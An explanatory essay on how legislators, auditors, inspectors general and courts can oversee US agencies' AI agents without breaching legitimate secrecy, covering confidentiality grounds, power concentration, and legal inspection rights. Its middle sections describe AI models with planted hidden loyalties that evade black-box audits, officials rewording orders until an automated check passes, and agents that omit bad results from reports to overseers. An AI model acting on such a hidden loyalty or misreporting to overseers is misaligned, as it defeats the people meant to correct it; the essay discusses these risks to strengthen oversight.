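# Overseeing government agencies' own AI agents without breaching legitimate confidentiality

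## Agency AI agents, the people who check them, and what may be kept secret

Government agencies now use AI agents to read records, search databases, write to members of the public and change files. A person steps in only at some points, or not at all. Legislators and their auditors, inspectors general and judges, all outside the agency's chain of command, have to find out what an agent did and whether the law allowed it. Much of what they need to read is secret, some of it for good reason, so the practical problem is to give them access without letting the secrets out. Most of the documented law and recent disputes are American.

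### What an agency agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools to take actions such as searching databases, sending messages or changing records. An agency agent is one that a government agency, or a contractor on its behalf, runs in the agency's own work.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses older and newer kinds of AI in one process. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the process starts with scoring, in which machine-learning models pick out tax returns with anomalies and the agency compares those returns with other data to find likely fraud or identity theft. In a pilot that IRS official Jim Clifford described in November 2026, an agent then reads what the taxpayer sends in reply, summarizes it, builds a case and hands it to an employee, who decides.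 Clifford said that "making judgments" would stay with people.

The scoring model is the easiest to audit because an auditor can run the same return through it again and expect the same score, and a score changes nothing until somebody acts on it. A chatbot is less predictable, but it gives its text to a person who can later explain what they did with it. An agent takes a series of actions itself, and a mistake at any step carries through to the end. If the IRS agent skips page four of a taxpayer's letter, its summary may still read well, and the employee will judge the case from a file that lacks the taxpayer's best evidence. The decision letter won't show the omission, so an auditor would need a record of the agent's steps to find it.

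An agency can also run as many copies of one agent as its computers can handle, so a single fault appears in every case at once, whereas five hundred clerks would each make different mistakes. An agent's instructions are mostly ordinary text, which an official can rewrite overnight without hiring or retraining anyone, so the agent that an auditor examined in March may be following different instructions in April under the same name.

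Officials disagree about how closely people should stay involved in AI agents' work. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, who said in October 2026 that his department no longer had the staff to keep a person in the loop. He would give agents minimal privileges, monitor the network continuously, and have them "do the work, and then report back to us". At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, spoke in favour of keeping people involved. If agencies adopt Rojas's approach, an overseer will often have no officer to question about a given step, and the agent's records will be nearly all the evidence.

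### How widely agencies use them

The largest published numbers come from the Pentagon, which in December 2025 opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. In September a deputy undersecretary gave the figure as 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it more or less daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported another official's count of more than 2 million weekly users. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had, so either the two officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong.

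The counts of agents are rising even faster. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that an official said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them in about two weeks. In June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page sponsored by Google, gives a count of more than half a million.

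These figures should be discounted, because Google supplies the tool that people used to build the agents, and none of the counts separates agents in daily use from those made in a training session and forgotten. Most of the agents are probably simple. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes them as "narrow, task-specific assistants" that a user sets up in plain English, and Google Cloud's examples include drafting award submissions and turning a large goal into a checklist. Some would barely meet the definition above. The figures do show that agents have become easy to make and that many people are making them.

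More consequential uses are coming. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one, along with worries about who governs such software. The ChatGPT and Grok models that joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil in August are approved for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The deputy undersecretary whom Harper quotes said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

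Civilian agencies have fewer publicly known agents, but some of them deal directly with the public. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, has one that handles 100,000 conversations with travellers a month. *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026) repeats a claim by Salesforce, the vendor, that the agent settles 96% of inquiries without passing them to a human. That figure doesn't measure how often the answers were right. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports $83 million in new funding for four projects, including agentic AI, at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation.

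The closest thing to a government-wide count of AI agents covers all kinds of AI. Civilian agencies report their AI uses each year to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). For 2025 they listed about 3,600, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the rise came from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425 and attributed the increase to a change in what it reports. The list omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies marked 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning roughly that AI is the main basis for a consequential decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

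### The screening agent

An invented example makes the later steps of oversight easier to follow. A border agency runs an agent that screens 40,000 travel applications a day. For each one it opens the form, searches a watchlist under several spellings of the name, looks up earlier trips, and so on, until it approves the application, refuses it or passes it to an officer. That comes to about 12 logged actions per application:

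40,000 × 12 = 480,000 log entries a day, or about 175 million a year.

A one-line change to the agent's instructions one night affects 40,000 people the next day. An auditor reading one entry every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 167 working days to read a single day's log. The watchlist is classified, and the applicants' files are private.

The size is realistic. Visitors from countries whose citizens need no US visa must first get an electronic travel authorization, known as ESTA, from CBP. The regulation tracker PRIA's *CBP Updates Traveler Forms, Seeks Feedback by 2026* gives CBP's estimate of 14,484,073 respondents a year, or about 39,700 a day. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, screens their data against law-enforcement sources, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CBP Proposes Broader ESTA Data Collection*. In December 2025 CBP announced that it planned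 to move ESTA to a phone app and let the app "auto-deny" some applications. *CBP keeps its app for US visitors secret* (2026), published by the campaign group behind Papers, Please!, objects that CBP proposed no rules for those denials. It is unclear whether the app would count as an agent, and the screening agent is not modeled on it.

### Who does the checking

A legislature writes the laws that agencies work under and approves their funding, and it oversees them to learn how they applied the laws and spent the money. It is the body that can ask whether an agency should have a particular agent at all. In the United States, Congress oversees classified agents mainly through its intelligence committees. Congress relies heavily on agencies' reports, and agencies now use AI systems to help write some of them. At the conference DefenseScoop covered in April, a Pentagon official said that a short-staffed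 team had used GenAI.mil to write a report it owed Congress, and that the team thought it was their best in five years. He didn't identify the report.

Legislators rarely have time to go through an agency's files, so a legislative auditor does it for them. The auditor checks whether a programme works as the agency describes and whether the agency follows the rules. Congress's auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In a review of 23 civilian agencies' lists of AI uses, GAO compared the entries with federal guidance and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen of those agencies had to update their lists. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later.

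An inspector general (IG) works inside the agency, looks for waste, fraud and abuse, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The post exists so that someone who knows the agency's systems and people can investigate them without taking orders from the managers under investigation. Employees can report problems to the IG, and an employee is likely to be the first to notice a problem with an AI agent.

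A court settles a dispute between the agency and someone it has harmed by deciding whether the agency acted lawfully in that case, and it can order a remedy. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon, which had labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told its staff to remove the company's products. Vincent reports that the judge found the label and the actions "illegal and baseless". That case concerned a supplier rather than an AI agent's actions, but a traveller refused by the screening agent would seek the same kind of ruling.

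### What may be kept secret

A good reason to withhold something from the public often doesn't justify withholding it from an overseer. The Freedom of Information Act lists the grounds on which US agencies may refuse a request from the public, but it explicitly gives them no authority to withhold anything from Congress. So for each ground, it helps to ask what harm disclosure would do and who could read the material without causing that harm.

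Intelligence agencies protect their sources and methods, meaning the informants, intercepts and techniques they use to gather information. Exposing these can lead to someone's death. If a man on the screening agent's watchlist learns which record matched him, he may be able to work out who informed on him. He can also learn about the records without seeing them, by submitting slightly different applications and noting which ones fail, so even detailed refusal statistics need care. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know could safely see this material. They can include an IG's staff, committee staff and, in a lawsuit, a judge.

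Military plans need to be restricted to the same readers, but usually for a shorter time. An enemy who knows the target list can move the targets, but most of that risk ends when the operation does. An agency can often release how frequently a targeting agent proposed the wrong building without revealing where the next strike will fall.

Open investigations are secret because suspects who learn of them may destroy evidence, flee, or pressure witnesses, and because a person who is never charged shouldn't be publicly known as a suspect. An inspector general or a judge can still read the file. The secrecy of a case should end when the case does, but detection methods stay sensitive for longer because a fraudster who knew which anomalies the IRS models flag would file a return without them. Clifford told Bracken's audience that the IRS faces about a billion unauthorized attempts a month to access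 information.

Disclosing personal data can expose the applicant or taxpayer to identity theft, blackmail or trouble with their home government. Because the secrecy protects that person, the agency can normally let them read their own file safely. Auditors can often work from files that replace names with codes, although a rare combination of nationality and travel dates may still identify someone.

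Officials' internal advice is protected so that they will write frankly before a decision. The harm from disclosure is that next time they write less, or write only what would look good in print. This harm fades with time, and Congress has barred agencies from using this ground to refuse public requests for records that are 25 or more years old. An auditor or inspector general who reads the advice and publishes only findings does little of this harm. An AI agent's own analysis has a weak claim to this protection, because the prospect of publication does not make software less frank, but the questions an official typed into the agent have a stronger one.

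Vendors' trade secrets include source code, the numerical weights that make up a model, and sometimes the standing instructions a company writes for it. A competitor who obtained them could copy the product, and firms might then stop selling to the government. Someone who doesn't compete with the vendor and signs a confidentiality agreement can inspect them without causing that harm. Agencies will often face trade secrecy claims because contractors are involved in much of their AI. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational federal AI uses for which developer information was available.

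None of these grounds justifies secrecy that only hides a mistake. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classifying national security information, forbids officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) uses almost the same words to limit what agencies may leave out of their public lists of AI uses. It also says that an agency must leave out only the sensitive details of a use and publish the rest.

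Both rules depend on motive, which is hard to prove, and the agency is the first to apply them to itself. The harder problem is that a record can be both properly secret and embarrassing. Suppose the screening agent refuses 3,000 travellers because of a watchlist entry that should have been removed years ago. The log of those refusals contains classified entries and private files, so the agency can withhold it from the public in good faith. Disclosing the number of refusals and the fact that the entry was out of date might well endanger no source and expose no traveller, but someone outside the agency has to read the log to find that out.

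## How unchecked government AI could concentrate power

AI agents could let a few people at the top of a government do things that used to take the cooperation of thousands. That is a more serious reason for outsiders to read the agents' logs than catching ordinary mistakes, such as an out-of-date watchlist entry, which agencies often made before they had AI.

### The argument

Presidents rely on officials and soldiers to arrest people and go through tax returns. These subordinates can refuse, stall, resign or call a journalist, and a leader who expects them to may never give the order. Even lawful orders sometimes aren't carried out. When Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, won the presidency in 1952, Harry Truman predicted that he would give orders and nothing would happen: "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army." Rozenshtein (2025) repeats the story in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*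 to argue that the real limits on presidents have always been practical.

Agents could remove those limits by taking over the work. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) write that software is unaffected by the legal protection for employees who refuse to break the law, or by the risk that those who go along will be prosecuted under a later president. Unless the law requires otherwise, for example by mandating agents that refuse unlawful orders, the three scholars expect agencies to optimize their agents for obedience. The My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public because insiders talked, but the scholars expect agents not to leak, because agencies will have to build them to keep secrets.

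The power that staff lose goes to whoever controls the agents' instructions. Suppose a minister wants the border agency to turn away members of an exiled opposition party. An order to human officers would have to pass through hundreds of people, any of whom might object or keep a copy, but a single official could add the order to an AI screening agent's instructions and delete it the next week.

The damage lasts only if courts, legislators and voters also fail to correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophe scenarios, argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available corrections fail. O'Keefe and his co-authors point to speed, since an agent may finish before a judge can order it to stop, and Rozenshtein adds secrecy. In his hypothetical example, a military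 cyber agent detects an intrusion at 3:47 a.m. and disrupts another country's air defences within three minutes. The president is told about the operation at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from CNN.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is the fullest statement of the danger. It describes three routes by which a small group, such as a head of state and a few allies or the leaders of an AI company, could seize power with hardly any human supporters.

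One way government AI could concentrate power is through systems that are openly loyal to an office-holder. A head of state could have the armed forces and civil agencies adopt AI systems that answer to him personally, citing security or efficiency. Once those systems do enough of the work, he would no longer need soldiers who agree to a coup.

Another risk is hidden loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the agency or the law but secretly serves someone else. A company executive, an official or a foreign intelligence service might plant it. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to them.

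The remaining route is exclusive access, which can concentrate power even when no AI system is disloyal. If a handful of people have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattack or weapons design, they have something like a large expert staff that nobody else can hire or question.

An auditor would have to look in different places for open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access. An openly loyal system has instructions that somebody can read. With a hidden loyalty, the instructions look fine because the problem is in the model. Exclusive access may involve a system that isn't on any agency's list. The paper is largely a forecast, and much of it concerns systems more capable than those agencies had when it was published.

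### Who would look for a hidden loyalty

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* mainly argues that an executive branch has every reason to search its models for loyalty to a vendor or a foreign state, but no such reason to search for loyalty to itself. It observes that every institution now placed to evaluate frontier models is inside the executive branch. AI companies depend on the same branch for contracts, chip export licences and antitrust decisions. Nobody would have to order a hidden loyalty, because a company can often guess what its most powerful customer would like.

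The foundation cites as precedent the pressure that Biden White House officials put on social media platforms to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional. The foundation wants Congress to put an evaluator outside the executive branch, possibly in the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

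Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted hidden loyalties in small test models and found that questioning the models mostly missed them, while checking the training data caught them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a publicly used model from Elon Musk's company xAI whose behaviour depended on who owned it, in a way the company had not disclosed. xAI called this unintended, and it may well have been, but users couldn't have told whether it was. Confirming which model an agency is running doesn't help either if the loyalty was in the approved model from the start.

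The threat may be manageable. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that there are few people a model would plausibly be secretly loyal to, so testers can check for loyalty to each in turn. It also argues that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so testers can use one company's model to check another's. This cross-check is weaker when the suspected beneficiary is a government with influence over all the companies.

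### A president's AI

Legal writers have mostly worried about a president having complete control of the executive branch, which falls short of a coup. Rozenshtein imagines a model, trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts, that checks every memo against them. Presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 big issues, but this model would also produce a presidential "opinion" on matters such as wetlands permits and organic food labels.

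In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies. Rozenshtein argues that software that can do this could also sort employees by loyalty. Meta couldn't have refused DOGE the model, because anyone can download Llama and run it.

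In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) replies that the greater power would come from information flowing up to a single model that advises the president. He also notes that most limits on AI use in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. This matters more to an overseer than which way the information flows, because a rule that the president can waive does not constrain the president.

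### Slower routes

Power can also shift little by little, under laws that stay the same.

Selective enforcement is probably the easiest abuse to hide. Congress set many penalties high on the assumption that officials would overlook most minor violations. An agency that can detect every violation can punish everyone, or it can choose its targets and cite a genuine offence by each. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes an executive who wants to use a regulator against political opponents. The executive must persuade many human officers to bend the rules the same way and keep quiet about it, whereas a language model reviewing the cases produces consistent, plausible justifications at any volume.

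The screening agent shows how small the trace could be. Say it normally refuses 2% of applications, or 800 a day. By chance alone that number would vary by about 28 either way:

√(40,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 28.

An instruction to refuse 20 extra journalists a day would be hard to detect amid this variation. Over a year, the 7,300 extra refusals would be more than chance could explain, but a busy summer or a new visa policy would also change the total by more than chance could explain. To tell these causes apart, an auditor would have to compare journalists with similar applicants, or read the instructions.

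Mass surveillance used to be expensive because people had to watch the footage and read the files. Rozenshtein says that Project Maven, the Pentagon's video-analysis program, lets 20 people do what once took 2,000. If a domestic agency made the same gain in efficiency, the staff who now follow 100 people could follow 10,000 without any legislature having voted for the increase.

Unchecked government AI could also make decisions that nobody can trace to a person. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about agents that act online without revealing that they work for a government, for instance by hacking a rival politician. The more common problem will be inside the agency, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls it the problem of "many hands". One company trains the model, another builds the agent around it, and an agency puts it to work. If a refused traveller asks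 who made the decision, each of the three could point to another.

Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, did this kind of damage with much simpler technology. According to *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), the scheme treated its debts as correct and left poor people to prove otherwise, which many found practically impossible. Ministers heard little of the suffering, and the policy ran far longer than it would have if clerks had been handling the complaints, though how much longer is guesswork. A royal commission into the scheme followed.

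### The case for obedient agents

Many people think that elected leaders should have more control over their agencies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator, at will. The majority reasoned that subordinates who use the president's power must be removable so that they stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". On this view, an official who quietly stalls an elected president's lawful policy is overruling the voters. The Washington Examiner's *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state* applies this idea by proposing that AI be used to cut the workforce and ensure that the remaining staff are loyal to the president. Not all conservatives agree. A later column in the same paper, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), criticizes the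 bureaucracy too, but warns about how fast the administration is automating it.

Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that Justice Sotomayor dissented in *Slaughter* because she thought the Court was concentrating too much power in the executive. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but wanted the agencies' lawmaking and judicial powers returned to Congress and the courts.

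The majority's argument depends on officials answering to the president and on voters being able to judge what the president did. Obedient AI agents strengthen the president's control, but if their instructions are secret, voters are less able to judge the president's actions. The opinion quotes Alexander Hamilton's complaint that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and an agent with untraceable orders would do the same. So people who want strong presidential control also have reason to want a record of what instructions the agents received and who gave them.

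Human officials also abuse their discretion. Some are lazy or prejudiced, and two officials in the same office can decide identical cases differently. Rozenshtein concedes that automated enforcement might be more consistent, accurate and just than what it replaces. That is a real benefit, but it depends on the instructions the AI is given.

Agents might even be easier to inspect than people, because an auditor can search a year of an agent's logged steps but not a clerk's memory. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that expert government had become nearly impossible to understand before AI arrived. For example, changing one number in a US air-pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks AI could let judges and legislators question such a record easily, and he would require agencies to keep a dossier on each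 system's purpose, testing and versions. But the benefits Caputo describes depend on AI being "deployed correctly", and the executive can keep them for itself by withholding the logs.

The security argument is that a country which waits for perfect oversight will lose to one that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which favours limits, admits that declining to use better systems "may appear irresponsible" to defence officials. It responds that human control of nuclear weapons, including disobedience, was necessary to avoid a worldwide war, and asks whether military AI would leave room for such disobedience. The security argument is a good reason not to require approval for every step in a fast-moving fight, but it has little force against reading the log a week later.

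### When the next government inherits the checks

The wrong people can gain control of an oversight system. Peterson sorts government actions into the clearly permitted, the clearly forbidden and the contested. The law doesn't settle the contested ones, but an agency that uses AI needs a procedure that marks each action "pass" or "flag". Reviewers will want the procedure to give the same answer every time, and that consistency lets insiders learn how it works.

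In Peterson's model, one government designs the safeguards, agencies adopt AI under pressure to modernize, and an autocratic successor then takes over with some probability. That successor can break the rules openly or search for abuses that the safeguards allow. Good records deter open violations. Once those are deterred, reforms that add both auditability and standardization can increase the total risk, because they make it easier to find the limits of what the safeguards allow.

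A made-up number shows how the search works. If each rewording of an improper order has a 1% chance of passing an automated check, and the tries are independent, an official who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A human lawyer would have become suspicious by about the fifth visit. An automated check can also flag the pattern if it counts the failed attempts and reports them to someone the official doesn't control.

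This is a formal model with no field data, and Peterson says that standardized procedures without AI have the same weakness. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up auditing. But the worry also applies to logs, because a record of everything employees asked an agent could help a new minister find those who raised legal doubts.

### How well the premises hold up

Plenty of historical evidence supports the claim that rulers need cooperation, but this is a less reassuring check on power than it sounds. Soldiers carried out the killings at My Lai, and the check worked only later, when somebody talked. Nobody can count the cases in which no one did. If refusals and leaks turned out to change very little, replacing people with AI agents would remove only a weak check.

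The check that reluctant officials place on a president may also be weakening without AI. A president who can replace them with willing ones has less need of AI to get around them. Caputo notes a new category of career policy jobs whose holders the government can fire at will. An executive order put the category into effect in June 2026. The ABA Journal describes the firings at the Federal Trade Commission as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

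The claim that agents will replace most of the staff is a forecast. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) repeats an unnamed official's statement that DOGE's ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". In May 2026, O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch. The IRS pilot leaves the decision to an employee. The forecast will look wrong if agencies run many more agents while people still make the consequential decisions and have enough time to think about them.

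The premise that AI agents will obey orders is only partly true of current systems, since commercial models refuse some requests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a fuller version of the article by O'Keefe and his co-authors, lists government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against misuse. These attempts suggest that the safeguards have some effect. But an agency that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't need a vendor's cooperation and can try to train the model not to refuse.

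It is disputed whether control passes to the person who writes the agents' instructions. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that control gradually shifts to the system that filters what the leader sees, so the leader ends up controlled by it. That view would gain support from cases where leaders changed the instructions but the agents' decisions stayed much the same.

The evidence on whether correction fails is mixed. The institute's list includes mass firings of inspectors general and the growing difficulty of getting preliminary injunctions, which halt a policy while a case is pending. Yet a judge ruled against the Pentagon over Anthropic in August, and on the day of *Slaughter* the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in her job while her case continued. The government's actions in those two cases were public. It is much more plausible that correction fails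 when no outsider knows what the government did, and access to records can help outsiders find out.

### Misuses an oversight scheme must detect

- An official gives an agent an order that breaks the law, and the agent carries it out.
- Instructions single out opponents, journalists or some other group for refusal, audit or investigation, while similar people pass.
- An agency uses agents to search or combine records about people it has no legal authority to monitor.
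- Managers use agents to rank employees by loyalty or to find whistleblowers.
- A model secretly favours a person, party, company or foreign state.
- A small group uses a powerful agent, or one with its safeguards removed, that the agency's overseers don't know exists.
- An agent takes a consequential action and no record shows who authorised it, or it hides from outsiders that it works for the government.
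- Officials time an agent's actions so that it finishes before a court or committee can respond.
- Officials reword an improper order until the automated legal check passes it.
- An agent leaves complaints, errors or bad results out of what it passes to ministers, legislators or auditors.
- Somebody alters or deletes the logs, or swaps the instructions just before an inspection.

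## Securing the legal right to inspect

Most of the misuses listed above leave traces in an agent's instructions and logs, so an overseer first needs a legal right to read them. On paper, US inspectors general have the widest right. GAO, Congress's auditor, has one nearly as wide and can sue to enforce it, though it lost when it tried in 2002. Congress can demand almost anything that would help it write laws, but the Constitution doesn't mention this power, so judges have had to work out its limits.

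### What an inspector general may demand

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 statutory inspectors general, 63 of them under the Inspector General Act of 1978. The president appoints 33 of those 63, with the Senate's consent, to departments and large agencies. The heads of smaller agencies appoint the other 30, so they choose the officials who oversee their agencies.

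Section 406 of title 5 of the US Code entitles an inspector general (IG) to timely access to all records, documents and "other materials" that are available to the agency and relate to the IG's work. Congress strengthened this right in 2016 after a long dispute at the Justice Department. The FBI had begun in 2010 to withhold some grand jury, wiretap and credit records from the department's IG, and in 2015 the department's lawyers decided that the law partly supported the FBI. Now an agency can refuse access only if another statute names the IG and expressly limits the access, although the attorney general can still withhold grand jury material. A general privacy law or a vendor's claim of trade secrecy is not enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2016 act also freed IGs from restrictions on matching computer records between agencies. An IG could therefore check payments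 made by a benefits agency's AI agent against death records without negotiating a matching agreement.

The right to inspect is harder to enforce when an agency refuses. An inspector general (IG) can subpoena a contractor, but must use other means to get documents from a federal agency. The IG reports the refusal to the agency's head, who may have ordered it.

If the problem is "particularly serious or flagrant", the IG reports it under section 405 to the agency's head, who must send the report to the relevant congressional committees within seven calendar days and may add comments. IGs seldom write these seven-day letters. The Environmental Protection Agency's acting IG wrote one in October 2019 because the agency's chief of staff wouldn't cooperate fully with an audit and an investigation. An IG whose agency withheld an AI agent's logs could do the same.

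Some department heads can stop an audit. Under section 408, the secretary of defense may do so to protect national security when the audit needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or similar matters. The IG must tell the committees within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give them reasons. That power could cover an audit of a targeting agent, but hardly one of an agent that drafts award submissions. Section 417 gives the secretary of homeland security a similar power over audits that touch certain sensitive matters, including counterterrorism, undercover operations and open criminal investigations. If the screening agent belonged to that department, its use of a classified watchlist would probably be enough for the secretary to stop an audit of it. Congress would learn that the audit had been stopped and why, but not what the IG would have found.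 Intelligence agencies outside the Defense Department have separate rules.

### GAO's route to court

GAO may evaluate any government program on its own initiative, when either chamber orders it to, or when a committee with jurisdiction asks. Section 716 of title 31 requires agencies to give it the information it needs about their duties, activities and finances, and lets it inspect their records. The same section sets out what happens when an agency refuses:

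1. If a record doesn't arrive within a reasonable time, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, writes to the head of the agency, stating the legal authority for the inspection and the reason for it.
2. The agency's head has 20 days to describe the record and explain the refusal.
3. If GAO still can't see the record, the comptroller general may file a report with the president, OMB, the attorney general, the agency and Congress.
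4. Twenty days after that report, GAO may sue in the federal district court in Washington.

The shortest path from letter to lawsuit is therefore 40 days, during which the screening agent would handle 1.6 million applications.

The president or the director of OMB can block the lawsuit by certifying two things during the second 20 days: that the agency could withhold the record from the public under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal advice or law enforcement, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to substantially impair the government's operations. Neither official may delegate the signature. Trade secrecy, personal privacy and classification as such aren't grounds for a certificate. But even without a certificate, GAO can't sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that certain other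 statutes specifically shield from it.

For the screening agent, a certificate could cover logs of watchlist searches as law enforcement records, and officials' questions to the agent as internal advice. A certificate covering a count of refusals by nationality would be harder to justify.

GAO has tested this route against a vice president. In 2001 Dick Cheney led a group that drew up the Bush administration's energy policy. Two Democratic congressmen asked GAO to find out whom the group had met and what it had cost. Both were ranking members, the most senior minority-party members of their committees. Cheney refused to hand over the records. Nobody had signed a certificate, and in February 2002 Comptroller General David Walker sued.

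Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December because Walker lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The refusal hadn't injured Walker himself. Any injury was to Congress, and neither chamber nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorized the suit. The judge never decided whether the statute entitled GAO to the records, and GAO didn't appeal.

In 2017 Congress amended section 716 to confirm that the comptroller general may sue to obtain records. This helps answer the complaint that Congress hadn't backed the suit, but a statute can't waive the standing requirement, which comes from the Constitution. GAO would be in a stronger position if a committee had first subpoenaed the same records, or if a whole chamber had voted to support the case, though it is uncertain whether even that would be enough.

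### What Congress may demand

The Supreme Court confirmed Congress's power to investigate in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), reasoning that a legislature can't write laws well without information. The Court described limits on that power in *Watkins v. United States* (1957), where it said that Congress may not expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure, and that a witness is entitled to know what subject a question bears on. Presidents also claim executive privilege, a constitutional protection for confidential advice that courts recognize but don't treat as absolute.

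A demand for an agent's instructions would usually meet the basic test easily, because Congress created the agency, pays for the agent and could pass a law about it.

The test is stricter when Congress seeks the president's papers. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's personal financial records from his accountants and banks. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well Congress had explained its purpose, and how heavily the subpoena would burden the president. It rejected Trump's argument that the committees had to show a specific and critical need, as well as the House's argument that any valid legislative purpose was enough.

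*Mazars* concerned private papers, and courts have not settled how far its test applies to official ones. A subpoena for the screening agent's logs concerns an agency's ordinary work, so the older test, which is easier to meet, should apply. A subpoena for a president's own conversations with an AI adviser would raise questions under both *Mazars* and executive privilege. A committee that expects a fight would help its case by naming the bill it is considering, limiting the dates, and explaining why published figures are not enough.

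Committees usually issue subpoenas through their chair or by majority vote, so the minority party normally can't compel disclosure. Section 2954 of title 5 offers a partial exception. Any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, may request information from an executive agency, and the agency "shall" supply it. In 2020 a federal appeals court let a group of House members sue to enforce such a request. The members later dropped the case, and in 2023 the Supreme Court vacated the ruling without deciding whether members can sue.

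### Are an agent's files "records"?

None of these laws mentions prompts or model weights. This matters most to GAO, because its right to inspect applies to an "agency record". A congressional committee can subpoena the vendor directly, regardless of whose records they are. An IG can also subpoena the vendor, but generally relies on Justice Department lawyers to enforce the subpoena in court.

The prompts that officials type on the agency's own systems, and the standing instructions its staff write, are almost certainly records. The Federal Records Act, which governs what agencies must keep, covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in its public business, if the information is worth preserving. An agency that wanted to withhold prompts would have a stronger argument that they reveal internal advice than that they are not records.

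An IG's right to see a vendor's own instructions is less certain. Commercial products often insert hidden instructions before whatever the customer writes, and the agency may never have seen them. An IG is entitled to what is "available to" the agency, which arguably includes these instructions if the contract lets the agency ask for a copy. Otherwise, the IG would probably need a subpoena.

Logs on a contractor's servers raise a similar problem for GAO. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data held by a federal grantee were not agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, because the agency had a right to obtain them but had never done it. By that reasoning, the screening agent's log would not be an agency record until the agency obtained it. Congress later extended the act to records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records-management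 purposes, but section 716 has no matching language. A court could still read section 716 more broadly, since disclosure to an auditor bound to confidentiality poses less risk than disclosure to the public.

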